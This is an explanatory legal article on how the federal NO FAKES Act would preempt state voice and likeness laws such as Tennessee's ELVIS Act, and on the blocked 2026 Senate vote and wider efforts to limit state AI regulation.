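### What the bill would leave to the states

The bill would override state claims that protect a person's voice or likeness against digital replicas in an "expressive work", a term it does not define. It makes an exception for state claims that existed on January 2, 2025, including claims over products that can make replicas. The ELVIS Act had been in force for six months by then, so its publication and tool clauses would survive. Illinois's amendments would also survive, because they took effect one day before that date.

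Later changes to state law are less certain to survive the federal bill. If Tennessee added a minimum award to the ELVIS Act next year, a defendant could argue that the stronger claim did not exist on the cut-off date. Federal law might also block a tool clause that another state copied now, at least for songs and films. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, describes the bill as overriding future state laws on digital replicas, but the bill's text is narrower and exempts election laws such as Tennessee's 2026 Act. A state could probably still require cloning services to check consent to prevent fraud, because that would protect people from deception rather than creating another right in a voice.

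The bill would classify the new right as intellectual property, which would settle the disagreement over Section 230 for claims under the bill. It does not classify state publicity claims that way, so a claimant suing a platform under the ELVIS Act could still lose in California.

### The blocked vote and federal override

On September 30, 2026, Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which avoids a formal vote but fails if one senator objects. Ted Cruz of Texas objected. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), citing Politico, reports that he worried the bill might cover satire by The Onion or AI-generated images that President Trump shares. Cruz had voted for the bill in committee and said he was willing to work with Blackburn. Coons called the bill the "most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

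The satire exemption addresses part of Cruz's objection, although the phrase "bona fide" could still lead to lawsuits. His objection did not defeat the bill, and Senate leaders could still bring it to an ordinary vote. The Senate does not appear to have voted on it since, and the bill will expire if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027. It would take effect 180 days after becoming law. People could not sue under it over conduct from before it became law, but someone whose voice had already been faked could still act against people who kept the fake available or published it again.

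The dispute is connected to a wider effort to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 Blackburn and Cruz negotiated a five-year limit on state AI laws. Blackburn then withdrew her support, partly out of concern for protecting Tennessee's artists, and the Senate removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1. Raw Story reports that an attempt to combine the NO FAKES Act with children's online safety rules and a federal override of state AI laws also failed in 2026.

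President Trump has also tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge some of them in court. The order cannot repeal the ELVIS Act, and the Act would be an awkward target because it never mentions AI and applies to human imitators as well as software. The administration also seems to favour some protection for voices. The RIAA's *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026) cites support in the White House's legislative framework for AI and quotes a recommendation for federal rules on digital replicas with clear exceptions for parody, satire and news.

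A future federal law could still affect Tennessee, depending on how Congress worded it. If it overrode only laws written for AI, the ELVIS Act would probably survive. If it barred states from holding AI developers responsible for their customers' wrongs, it would threaten negligence claims and Illinois's rule on helpers more than Tennessee's tool clause, which holds a supplier responsible for its own product. A ban on any state rule that burdens AI development could override the tool clause too, but still let Tennessee punish the person who publishes a clone.
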